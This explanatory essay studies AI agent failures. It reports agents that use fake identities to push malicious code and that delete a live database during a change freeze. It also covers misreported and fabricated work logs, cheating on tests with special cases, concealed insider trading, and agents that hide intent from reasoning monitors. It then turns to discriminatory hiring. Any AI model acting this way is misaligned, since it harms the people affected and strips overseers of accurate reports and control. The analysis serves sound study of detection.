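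Suppose an approved order is worth 10 points to the approval-seeking agent and an accurate report is worth 1. The agent writes the false date because it brings approval and scores 10, while the true date brings a rejection and scores only 1. If the manager were certain to approve the order either way, the true date would score 11 and the false date 10, so the agent would write the true date. The agent therefore wrote the false date to get approval.

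For a single outcome, the condition is

E(U | *a*) ≤ E(U | *a′*, with the outcome fixed as *a* would have produced it),

where U is what the agent scores, E is its expected value, *a* is the action taken and *a′* is the alternative. In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 11. The full definition also covers agents that act for several reasons at once, and it requires the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition, which keeps side effects out.

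The agent also intended the manager's false belief. If she were certain to believe that the valves would arrive in time, even after reading the true date, she would approve the order and the honest report would again score 11. Ward and colleagues count such intermediate steps as intended because they are a means to the end. The agent did not intend to idle the production line. If the line were certain to stand idle either way, the false date would still score 10 and the true one 1, so the agent would not change its message. An investigator therefore shouldn't expect a manipulative agent to show any sign of wanting to do damage.

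Nobody can read such scores directly from a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. This definition is the basis for talk of functional intent. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4, instructing the model to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. These were single exchanges under an explicit instruction, so they illustrate the definition but do not show how often models steer people unprompted.

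*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) builds on this idea to define deception. One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the statement, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would act differently had it observed the statement to be false.

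The approval-seeking agent meets all three conditions if, for example, it tells the manager that the order will arrive on 12 May but books the unloading dock for 26 May. The misreading agent may want the order approved just as much, and the manager ends up with the same false belief. But it books the dock for 12 May because it acts on that date everywhere. Wanting to influence a decision doesn't make an agent deceptive, since an honest adviser wants that too.

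Sahbane and colleagues also showed that software can learn to deceive from rewards alone. In one of their two small games, a weak player would rather retreat, but its opponent attacks only players that seem weak. Agents trained without a safeguard learned to stand and defend as if they were strong. The games had a single round and the opponent's strategy was fixed, so they were much simpler than office work, but they show that a developer can create a deceptive system without intending to.

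### What the sceptic can still say

One objection to functional intent is that it is too broad. Ward and colleagues admit that the behavioural definition could apply to almost any system that adapts, and by that standard a thermostat intends to warm the room. They reply that the definition is more appropriate the better an observer can model the system as rationally pursuing a goal. They prove that the definition matches an agent's own reasons when the agent always chooses the best action under every change to its environment. They concede that it is unclear how far this describes a language model.

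The behavioural test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, because it stopped once he no longer needed teaching. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can change other things too, which complicates practical tests for intent.

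Another difficulty is that a model could pass the behavioural test by imitation, even if nothing in it resembled a plan. A model trained on records of sales conversations might press a buyer until she agrees and then stop, because salespeople do. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for language models. Some philosophers prefer to say that technology exerts "manipulation-like" influence, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense.

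These objections are good reasons not to attribute awareness, malice or blame to an agent, but they weaken the functional claim less. A thermostat may have a functional aim, but it doesn't manipulate, because it doesn't pursue that aim through anybody's beliefs. Whether the approval-seeking agent plans or imitates, the manager can expect it to misstate dates when the truth would lose it an approval, which is when she most needs the truth. The misreading agent's mistakes should fall in both directions, and some will make a delivery look later than it is. Better table-reading would correct those mistakes but wouldn't change the approval-seeking agent's behaviour.

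Calling the agent manipulative does not excuse the company behind it. Carroll and colleagues stress that, under their notion of intent, designers are still responsible for building safe systems.

### Fake identities and hidden incentives

La Malfa and colleagues classed only eight of their 8,356 generated scenarios as manipulative behaviour, although three of the eight are rated critical in severity. They also compared their categories with ten earlier classifications of AI risk. Only two fully covered manipulative behaviour by agents, and the other eight either treated deception as something people do with a model or left it out. The small number of scenarios is therefore weak evidence about the danger, and cases with real people are more informative.

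The clearest example is an incident during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges with several models. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, dates the incident to 25–28 July 2026. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the standard safety classifiers to see how the agents behaved under permissive conditions. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

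In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. AISI knows of no real-world harm from any of the attempts.

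The invented supporter is much stronger evidence of functional intent than a wrong date in a report, because a wrong date can be a slip, while inventing a supporter has hardly any use except to make the maintainer believe that other people want the change. The agent combined trickery with pressure to pursue a goal it already had. An investigator should record this as both manipulation and an unauthorised action. The attempt failed, but that doesn't count against intent.

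AISI's paper, as Willison quotes it, leaves open how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the test, it still tried to win approval by creating a false impression, but the case would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it recognises as real. News reports vary in how firmly they describe the conduct. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, quotes the phrase "novel and potentially deceptive". DHInsights writes that the agent chose to manipulate people, lied to the maintainer and doctored the record when caught. If it did doctor the record, that supports the charge of deception, because an agent that had merely made a mistake would have little reason to do so.

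The ten runs are about 8% of the total, but they include unsanctioned actions of every kind, so the figure is not a rate of manipulation. The agents were also attempting hacking challenges with some of their safeguards off. An agent that orders valves has different incentives and opportunities to take unsanctioned actions.

Experiments on advice are closer to ordinary office work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites Shen and colleagues, who found that agents pursuing hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. A customer who asks a shop's agent which printer to buy is in a similar position if the agent secretly favours the one with the highest profit margin.

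Shen and colleagues used a model designed to manipulate, so their result shows that such an agent can change people's beliefs, but not that agents adopt hidden aims on their own. The Mythos 5 agent chose deceptive means without being asked to, but failed to convince its target. Good advice also changes beliefs, so a change in belief is not enough to establish manipulation. The relevant measure is how much further a hidden incentive shifts people's beliefs than honest advice on the same question would.

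If the shop wrote the hidden incentive into the agent's instructions, the shop is manipulating its customers through the agent. The agent may still have functional intent, because it would recommend another printer if the margins changed.

### When an outsider manipulates the agent

An agent can also be manipulated. Suppose a fraudster writes to the misreading agent's more careful successor, pretends to be the valve supplier, and promises delivery on 12 May. The agent passes the date on to the manager. It has read the message correctly and isn't trying to mislead her. The fraudster is the manipulator, and the agent's failure is an erroneous action, because it misjudged who was writing. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition of belief, the fraudster deceived the agent, because the agent acted as though the message was genuine and would have acted differently had it known otherwise. This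 definition doesn't require any claim about the agent's inner life.

*Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail, is mostly about this situation. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who controls how it runs, from non-owners, who can only talk to it. They also warn that a displayed name does not prove authority. In several of the eleven failure cases, agents obeyed people who had no right to instruct them, disclosed sensitive information, or were vulnerable to someone posing as the owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

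In one case, an agent disabled its own email client because of a dispute that an outsider framed as a matter of confidentiality. It did so because it had no tool for deleting a single email, and it did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. The agent's owner lost a working mailbox, and the secret may have been no safer. The outsider pressured the agent, but the disproportionate response was the agent's own error.

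Some attempts failed. Shapira and colleagues describe five more cases, including ones in which agents refused to help with a forged email, rejected an attempt at social engineering, and shared their suspicions about a request with one another. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, so the weaknesses were not confined to one company's product. The cases don't show how often an ordinary stranger would succeed, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one success to prove that a weakness existed.

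Shapira and colleagues attribute part of the problem to their agents' inability to tell reliably when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to the owner, even though the agents could carry out sub-tasks such as sending an email. An experienced clerk who gets an odd request from someone claiming to be the finance director will call the director's office to check. An agent that lacks this habit, and that receives the owner's messages and a stranger's as text in the same input, has much less basis for judging who sent a request.

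A manipulated agent can also manipulate the people who rely on it. If the fraudster only gives the agent a false date, the agent passes it on to the manager in good faith, and the company can prevent a repeat by verifying who sends such messages. If the fraudster instead persuades the agent to keep the true date from the manager until she has approved the order, the agent is both a victim and a manipulator, because it withholds the date to influence her decision. Verifying senders might have stopped the fraudster, but once the agent has accepted the instruction, the manager also needs a way to see the supplier's table herself.

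## False reports of finished work, and how to tell an error from deception

The purchasing manager could have compared the delivery date with the supplier's table, but an agent's account of its own work is harder to check because usually nobody watched it work. Suppose the clerk asks her agent to compare 40 suppliers' account numbers with the bank's register before she releases the month's payments. The register stops responding after the twelfth lookup, but the agent reports, "All 40 accounts checked, no discrepancies."

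This is an unsupported completion claim, a statement that the agent did or checked something when no record shows that it did. The work may still be correct. The code might pass the tests that an agent falsely reported running, and all 40 account numbers may well match. But the clerk releases the payments believing that the agent has checked every account, when it has not checked 28 of them.

The report is a defective output whatever the reason for it. It is also manipulative behaviour if the agent had functional intent, meaning that it made the claim because of what the clerk would then believe or do. The sentence reads the same either way. (Agents in *Agents of Chaos* also reported unfinished work as done.)

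### Deception, fabrication and false assurance

Al Hasan and Biswas used three labels for misleading reports among their 547 failures of coding agents.

| Label | Incidents | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 86 | The agent claims, without evidence, that it took an action or investigated a problem. | It repeatedly claims to have reverted a configuration change that is still in place. |
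| Fabrication | 53 | The agent also forges evidence, such as a terminal log, to make a task look complete. | After causing a crash, it produces a false history of code changes that deflects the blame. |
| False assurance | 50 | The agent presents a flawed, unsafe or unverified solution in an authoritative tone that discourages checking. | It calls code ready for production although the code has 16 serious security holes. |

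The labels can overlap, so their counts can't be added up to get the number of incidents. None of the 185 academic papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed covered any of the three.

Al Hasan and Biswas state that their labels describe observable patterns in the output, not the model's internal intent. An agent that misread an error message and reported success in good faith would still count as a case of deception. The figure of 86 therefore counts unsupported claims, and nobody knows how many of them involved anything like an intent to deceive.

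Even forged evidence doesn't settle whether a false report is an error or deception. Terminal logs, like court citations, have a regular form, so a model can generate a convincing one without having run anything. If reports of finished work usually include a log, a model that invents a report may invent the log as well.

Al Hasan and Biswas's main example involves the agent that changed a configuration file although a developer had told it only to add code. When the developer objected, the agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, said it had reverted the file and that a git diff, which lists code changes, showed none, but the changes were still there.

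Al Hasan and Biswas write that the agent performed no revert, but the developer complained that it "didn't complete the revert", which could mean that it tried and failed. The claim about the diff is ambiguous too. Without options, git diff lists only changes not yet staged or committed, and the developer also said that the agent had pushed code without waiting for approval. If the altered file was part of that push, a real diff could have come back empty, and the agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a true result. If it never ran the command, it made the result up. Only the command log could show which happened.

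Complaints also come only from users who noticed a problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that conflicted with the agent's records or went beyond what those records established, and 57 contained three or more.

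Most of these claims probably exaggerate real work rather than invent it. In a separate set, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, while only 13 misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update didn't change. The set may undercount invented claims, because users notice a broken feature when they try it but may never discover that a reported test didn't run.

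### Four possible causes

An agent can lose or misread a tool result. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran a code checker called Biome but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line said that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside error messages. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy after reading a status message that referred to the previous version.

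An agent may also report success because it is imitating the reports people write. People write up finished jobs more often than abandoned ones, so after a long series of edits, the most likely continuation is a summary saying that everything works. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, contains reports that fit this explanation. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly created agents, the coding agent said that code worked when the final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required files in both test cases, but that program differed from every version it had run. The model may have imitated the usual closing summary, or it may have tested an earlier version and lost track of its later edits. No study discussed here distinguishes between these two explanations.

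If a grader rewards confident statements of completion, training can favour reports of success whether or not they are true. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the predictions more accurate. Persuasive wording does not work on every grader. In another experiment they cite, fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

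OpenAI saw a related effect in its own product in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected the cause was a combination of training changes, including one meant to make better use of user feedback. Flattery and false test results are different problems, but both can please the person giving the feedback.

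An agent conceals a failure when it has registered the failure and words its report so that the user won't learn of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model managed a stock portfolio under pressure to perform and received an insider tip. In some runs it wrote in its reasoning, "I can't admit to acting on insider information", and then gave its manager a different account of the trade. The inaccurate disclosures reported for GPT-6.1 Astra may be another example.

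These causes can overlap, since training can instill a habit of concealment or of adding a stock phrase to every job. But they lead to somewhat different predictions about repeated runs.

| Cause | Direction of the false claims | Effect of a log that the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or misread result | Both ways, unless the software tends to drop error messages | Little |
| Imitation of success reports | Mostly success | Little, unless the model learned that reports with logs attached are more exact |
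| Training that rewards apparent success | Mostly success | Depends on whether the graders could see the logs |
| Concealment | Almost always success | Large |

### Errors in one direction

An agent that misreads results at random should sometimes report failure after succeeding. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

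The pattern is striking, but the sample is small. If one in ten admissions of failure were wrong, a set of 21 would still contain no wrong ones about 11% of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). One of the nine reports also contained an error that didn't flatter the agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed that one of them had scored 36 and 22. The same report left out four tasks on which the agent had made the results worse.

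If an agent falsely reports success more often than failure, random misreading is a less likely explanation, but the imbalance doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive. Imitation and training would both produce too many success reports. Lost results can also produce too many, because the filter on Biome's output could hide errors but not add false ones. An investigator should therefore count the bad results that reached the model but were missing from its report.

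The investigator can also test whether the model read those results correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) recommends asking controlled questions about the evidence, because a model's own explanation is unreliable. For the clerk's agent, the investigator could stop a run just before the report and ask how many lookups returned a result. If the agent usually answers "12", it can read the tool results, and misreading is unlikely to explain "All 40 accounts checked". But the question might direct the model to information it would otherwise have overlooked, so the answer shows only that the information was available.

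### When the truth would do just as well

If an agent makes a false claim to get its work accepted, it should stop making that claim when acceptance is certain. The investigator can tell the clerk's agent that she will close the task whether or not the lookups worked, and see whether it still claims to have checked all 40. If it does, getting the work accepted can't be the main reason for the claim.

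In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a large scale, using 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contained routine requirements, and the other added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to go unchecked, or a conflict between goals. In some tasks a tool failed with an explicit error message, and the agent had to report what had happened.

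Across the nine models, the average rate of misleading conduct in the tool-use tasks rose from about 10% in the neutral version to 51% in the other version. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 2% to 37% and DeepSeek V4-Pro from 24% to 81%. An agent that simply misread error messages should have done so about as often in both versions, so the increase is good evidence that the reports depended on the agent's situation as well as on the tool results.

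The study by Xu and colleagues is weaker evidence that any individual report was deceptive. They define deception as goal-directed, but their automatic judge looked for reports that misrepresented facts in the agent's input, and a model can overlook a fact in its input. Some of the 10% found under neutral conditions may therefore be ordinary errors. Some of the added conditions also resemble instructions. In one, an agent assessing an insurance claim has to preserve the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that hides contrary evidence in that task may be following its employer's request as it interprets it.

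In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) happened to ask the agent for the truth when it no longer had anything to lose by telling it. He gave Claude models programming tasks with altered tests that no correct program could pass, so any model that passed had cheated. In the baseline runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, always by adding a special case to fit the faulty test. Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120.

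To study the agents' reports, Ghosh examined 55 cheats, including some from later runs. During the task, Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no text for the user. After each task, he told the agent that the work was finished and asked what it had changed and what the user should know. The agents disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Sonnet and Opus had thus omitted something important during the task but said nothing false about it. The disclosures are encouraging, but they came after the submissions had passed, so they don't show what the agents would have written if acceptance of the work had depended on the report.

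### When the user can check

The most informative experiment for telling an error from deception changes only what the user can see. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should restart the same agent from the same saved state with only that thing changed. Studies more often have a person or a model infer causes from finished transcripts.

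Suppose a test team restores the clerk's agent 200 times to the moment just after the register fails. In 100 runs, the team tells the agent in its instructions that the clerk will see only the final message. In the other 100, the team tells it that she will also see a log of every lookup. Everything else is the same.

If the agent claims a full check in 40 runs without the visible log and 38 with it, the log made no clear difference. That suggests error, because an agent that misread the result has no reason to change its report when someone can check it. But a fixed habit of reporting success, or concealment that took no account of the log, would give the same result. The samples are also too small to rule out a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −12 to +16 percentage points.

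If the false claims fall from 40 to 5, chance is not a plausible explanation, because the confidence interval for the drop runs from about 25 to 45 percentage points. The agent reports differently when it knows it is being checked. It can evidently also report accurately from the same starting point, so a result that never reached the model is a poor explanation for the false claims, unless the agent repeated the lookups when it knew about the log.

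The team still can't conclude that the agent was hiding anything. The sentence about the log may have reminded the agent to reread its results, in which case the first 40 false claims were careless. A third group of 100 runs could test this by telling the agent to reread its tool results, without mentioning that anyone will see them. About five false claims in that group would suggest carelessness, while about 40 would suggest that the false claims depend on whether the clerk can check them. If they do depend on that, the agent has functional intent in the behavioural sense. The result still wouldn't show whether the agent plans its reports or has learned a pattern from its training, or whether there is any awareness or malice.

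Ghosh's work shows why the third group matters, although he measured cheating rather than false reports. On 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times under the ordinary instructions. It cheated eight times when a notice said that an AI reviewer would check the transcript for cheating, and six times when the notice said only, "This session is recorded." But it cheated just once when plainly instructed not to write special cases for tests, with no mention of monitoring. When cheating falls after a warning about monitoring, it may therefore be partly because the model has a clearer idea of what counts as cheating.

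In another study, Ghosh gave Sonnet a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet still cheated in four cases but did not use the second command line in any of them. An agent trying to hide its cheating would presumably have used it, but four cases are too few to be conclusive.

### Logs, reasoning traces and measurements inside the model

An investigator can usually tell from a complete log whether a claim had support. The clerk's log would show 12 results, a failed thirteenth lookup and nothing afterwards. The investigator also needs the system and tool documentation that Ezell and colleagues ask for, because the same log entry can mean different things in different software. For example, a tool might record a lookup as "complete" as soon as it has sent the request.

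The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it. Ghosh showed in a scripted demonstration that one rewrite of the agent's transcript could hide two tool calls from a simple keyword checker, while a signed copy kept elsewhere still contained them. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 pilot runs, but some of the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had looked into tampering with theirs, so the precaution seems sensible.

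Logs can also make an agent look less honest than it was. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh tried labeling runs by the agent's actions alone. Across 12 runs in which the instructions did not forbid editing tests, this method marked nine as false claims of completion because the agent had edited a test it couldn't pass. In all nine, the agent disclosed the edit in its report, sometimes describing it as the correction of a typo. An investigator therefore has to compare the log with everything the agent told the user.

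A reasoning trace can add evidence of intent. If the clerk's agent writes that the register failed and that it will leave this out, a misreading is no longer a plausible explanation. Ghosh cites research in which a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. In the same research, heavy training against the monitor taught the model to leave its intent out of its reasoning while it continued to cheat. Developers who penalise a model for incriminating reasoning may therefore lose this evidence without stopping the cheating.

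A trace that contains nothing suspicious proves little. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, examined 1,580 unmet goals and broken safety rules in failed runs by four models. In 990 of these cases (63%), the recorded text contained no reason for what the agent had done. Some providers also withhold the reasoning. Ghosh's records contain none for the Claude models because Anthropic's interface omits it by default.

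Researchers with access to the model itself can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activity. A probe might indicate that the model represented the lookups as failed while it generated "All 40 accounts checked". That would make misreading less likely, but imitation and concealment would both remain possible. Training a probe for concealment itself requires known examples of concealment. Ghosh planned such an analysis but had to drop it because none of the pilot's 36 runs contained a hidden failure. If he had trusted labels based on actions alone, he would have trained the probe on cases of open disclosure.

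### Why a confession is weak evidence

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that when the user, Jason Lemkin, questioned the agent, it called the incident "a catastrophic failure on my part" and admitted to running unauthorised commands, violating explicit instructions and panicking when its queries came back empty.

Lemkin could use the logs to check the agent's confession that it had run the commands and that the queries had returned nothing. He couldn't check its claim that it had panicked, and nothing suggests that the agent had any record of panicking either. People who apologise for a disaster at work often say they panicked, so a model generating an apology is likely to use the word whatever caused the deletion.

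The way Lemkin asked also matters, because a model that is accused generates text that fits the accusation. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin even asked the agent for a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff, and argues that forcing such admissions is a bad idea. The PocketOS agent's "confession" came about in a similar way.

The Replit agent also initially told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, which appears to have been misleading. An agent trying to hide the damage would be unlikely to call it permanent, so this statement looks more like an error than concealment.

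A model's fluent explanation of its mistake is not a sign of insight either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which answer came from a 17-year-old, then told them which one it was and collected their explanations. One model was far more self-critical than the rest. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations and opened 108 by thanking the user. Its guesses also showed the strongest bias. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

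Agents sometimes admit that a claim was wrong when nobody can show that it was. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that agents had conceded were wrong, and for 56 of them (14%) the records did not establish what state the work had been in. Some of those agents may have yielded to a mistaken user. An investigator can measure this tendency by challenging true claims as well as false ones. If an agent withdraws 30 of 100 true claims and 35 of 100 false ones, its admissions are almost no evidence that a claim was false.

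Neutral questions should help. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks a model whether its last response contained inaccurate statements or left out key facts, then sorts the answers into confessions, denials and others. Ghosh's request for a final report was similarly open, and a person checked every label recording whether the agent had disclosed the cheat. That makes his 55 disclosures much better evidence than Lemkin's apology, though they are evidence about what the agents did, not why they did it.

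### Random and systematic failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to study failures without asking the model anything. It divides a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the accurate report counts as 0 and the false claim as 1, and the agent makes the false claim in a fraction *q* of repeated runs of the same task. The mean squared error is then *q*, which is the sum of the squared bias, *q*², and the variance, *q*(1 − *q*). An agent that makes the false claim in 40% of runs has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, so 60% of its error is random. If it makes the claim in every run, none of its error is random.

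Investigators need to run each task several times to see whether the error depends on the task. Suppose one agent makes the false claim 40% of the time on each of ten tasks, and another makes it every time on four of them and never on the other six. Both have the same overall rate, but the second agent's error is entirely systematic, so the investigator should look for something the four tasks have in common.

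Systematic errors need not come from a motive, because a tool that always hides its error messages causes them too. Random errors can also involve deception. If an agent conceals its failures in 5% of runs, 95% of its error is variance, the random component, even if every false claim goes in its favour. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore doesn't reliably show whether it was a mistake or deception, although a strongly systematic pattern gives an investigator something definite to test.

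Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

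This is some evidence that error usually explains failures in long jobs, but false success reports may be an exception. Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals behind their tasks were well specified, and they worry that systematic errors would dominate where the goals were not. A grader that rewards claims of success sets a badly specified goal. The one-sided errors in *AgentSWE* fit that worry better than they fit the general trend, though nine reports is a small sample.

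### The criticism of scheming studies

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that researchers have been too quick to conclude that AI systems are "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes about signing chimpanzees, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

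Summerfield and colleagues object that many of the AI studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe the results in language that assumes beliefs and desires. One well-known anecdote comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the document released with the model. The model supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Summerfield and colleagues say that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, and that the full transcript is not public.

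A study of models playing chess against a strong program counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may simply have made a bad move. They add that false statements in studies of deception may also be mistakes.

They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and not all of their objections apply to every study. They accept, for example, that OpenAI's o3 was hacking when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games. Their paper dates from July 2025, and some later studies have stronger designs. Xu and colleagues ran every task in a neutral version, so the complaint about missing controls doesn't apply to their study, but their scenarios may still prompt the behaviour they measure. When they combined inducements, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from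 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while its outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the scenarios with more inducements made the manipulation obvious. If so, the rates depend partly on how suspicious a scenario looks, and an ordinary office task may produce quite different rates.

Ghosh came closer to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for by registering his hypotheses before the paid experiments, and several of the hypotheses failed. He had expected his tamper-proof records to catch cheats that an AI judge would miss, but the judge caught all 11 cheats, and fixed rules applied to the records caught one.

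## Discriminatory outcomes

A discriminatory outcome is unjustified worse treatment or worse results for a group of people. Investigators can usually detect one only by comparing many decisions, whereas they can often expose a false report by reading the log of a single run. Discriminatory outcomes are also the most familiar of the four categories. Nine of the ten earlier classifications of AI risk that La Malfa and colleagues compared with their own cover them fully, perhaps because employers used software to screen job applicants long before they had agents.

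### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Suppose a company uses an agent to choose which applicants for a clerk's job get an interview. If the hiring manager tells it to prefer people under 35, the company is deliberately treating older applicants worse. If the agent, without any such instruction, scores the same CV lower when the birth date is earlier, the treatment is still unequal, though nobody intended it.

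The agent might also ignore age and reject everyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history. This rule treats all applicants the same way, but its effect is unequal because it rejects a larger share of those who have been seriously ill or have raised children.

US lawyers call intentional unequal treatment "disparate treatment" and the unequal effect of a neutral practice "disparate impact". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a plaintiff claiming disparate impact in an age case must identify the practice at issue and show that it caused a significant disparity that harms a protected group, but she doesn't have to prove intent.

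An unequal effect is not always discriminatory. A haulage firm can reject applicants without a lorry licence even if fewer women than men hold one, because the job requires it. The same requirement would be much harder to justify for an office job.

"Intended" also has more than one meaning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of over 1,700 risks, codes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that standard, a manager who learns that the six-month rule removes more disabled applicants, and keeps it anyway, produces the disparity intentionally. Functional intent is narrower. It excludes the disparity if she would keep the rule even if it affected everyone equally, because the disparity is then a side effect and not her aim. The category covers disparities of both kinds because the applicants lose the same interviews either way.

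### How an agent can meet its target and still discriminate

Agents pursue the targets people give them, and those targets may not account for what makes a result unfair. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic agent that puts off difficult cases because it is rewarded for the number it handles. If patients who need an interpreter take longer, the agent can meet its target every day by seeing them last.

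Hiring targets have a similar weakness. A company might ask an agent for 20 interviewees who are likely to stay for two years, and measure success by how many do. If all 20 stay, the agent has a perfect score, even if it rejected every equally suitable applicant over 50. The company has no record of how long the rejected people would have stayed.

A count of errors can mislead too. Suppose 500 qualified northerners and 500 qualified southerners apply to a company, and it tries two agents.

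| | Northerners wrongly rejected | Southerners wrongly rejected | Total errors | Qualified applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 100 | 450 northerners, 450 southerners |
| Agent B | 50 (10%) | 0 | 50 | 450 northerners, 500 southerners |

Agent B makes half as many errors as agent A, so a company that looks only at the total will choose it. That choice can be defended if the company interviews everyone who passes and has a job for each of them, because B rejects no more northerners than A does and wrongly rejects 50 fewer southerners. But if the company has 100 interview places and fills them at random from those who pass, northerners get about 50 places with agent A and 47 with agent B. The company needn't go back to A, but it should find out why B errs only about northerners.

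None of the rejected northerners could discover the problem from their own cases, because a rejection by B looks the same as a rejection by A. They may not know that software was involved. Experts think this may be why few applicants have sued over AI screening, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report.

### What the four-fifths guideline establishes

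Suppose an agent invites 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women. The women's rate is 0.70 of the men's (21 ÷ 30). This is generally evidence of adverse impact under a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which sets the threshold at four fifths (0.80) of the highest group's selection rate.

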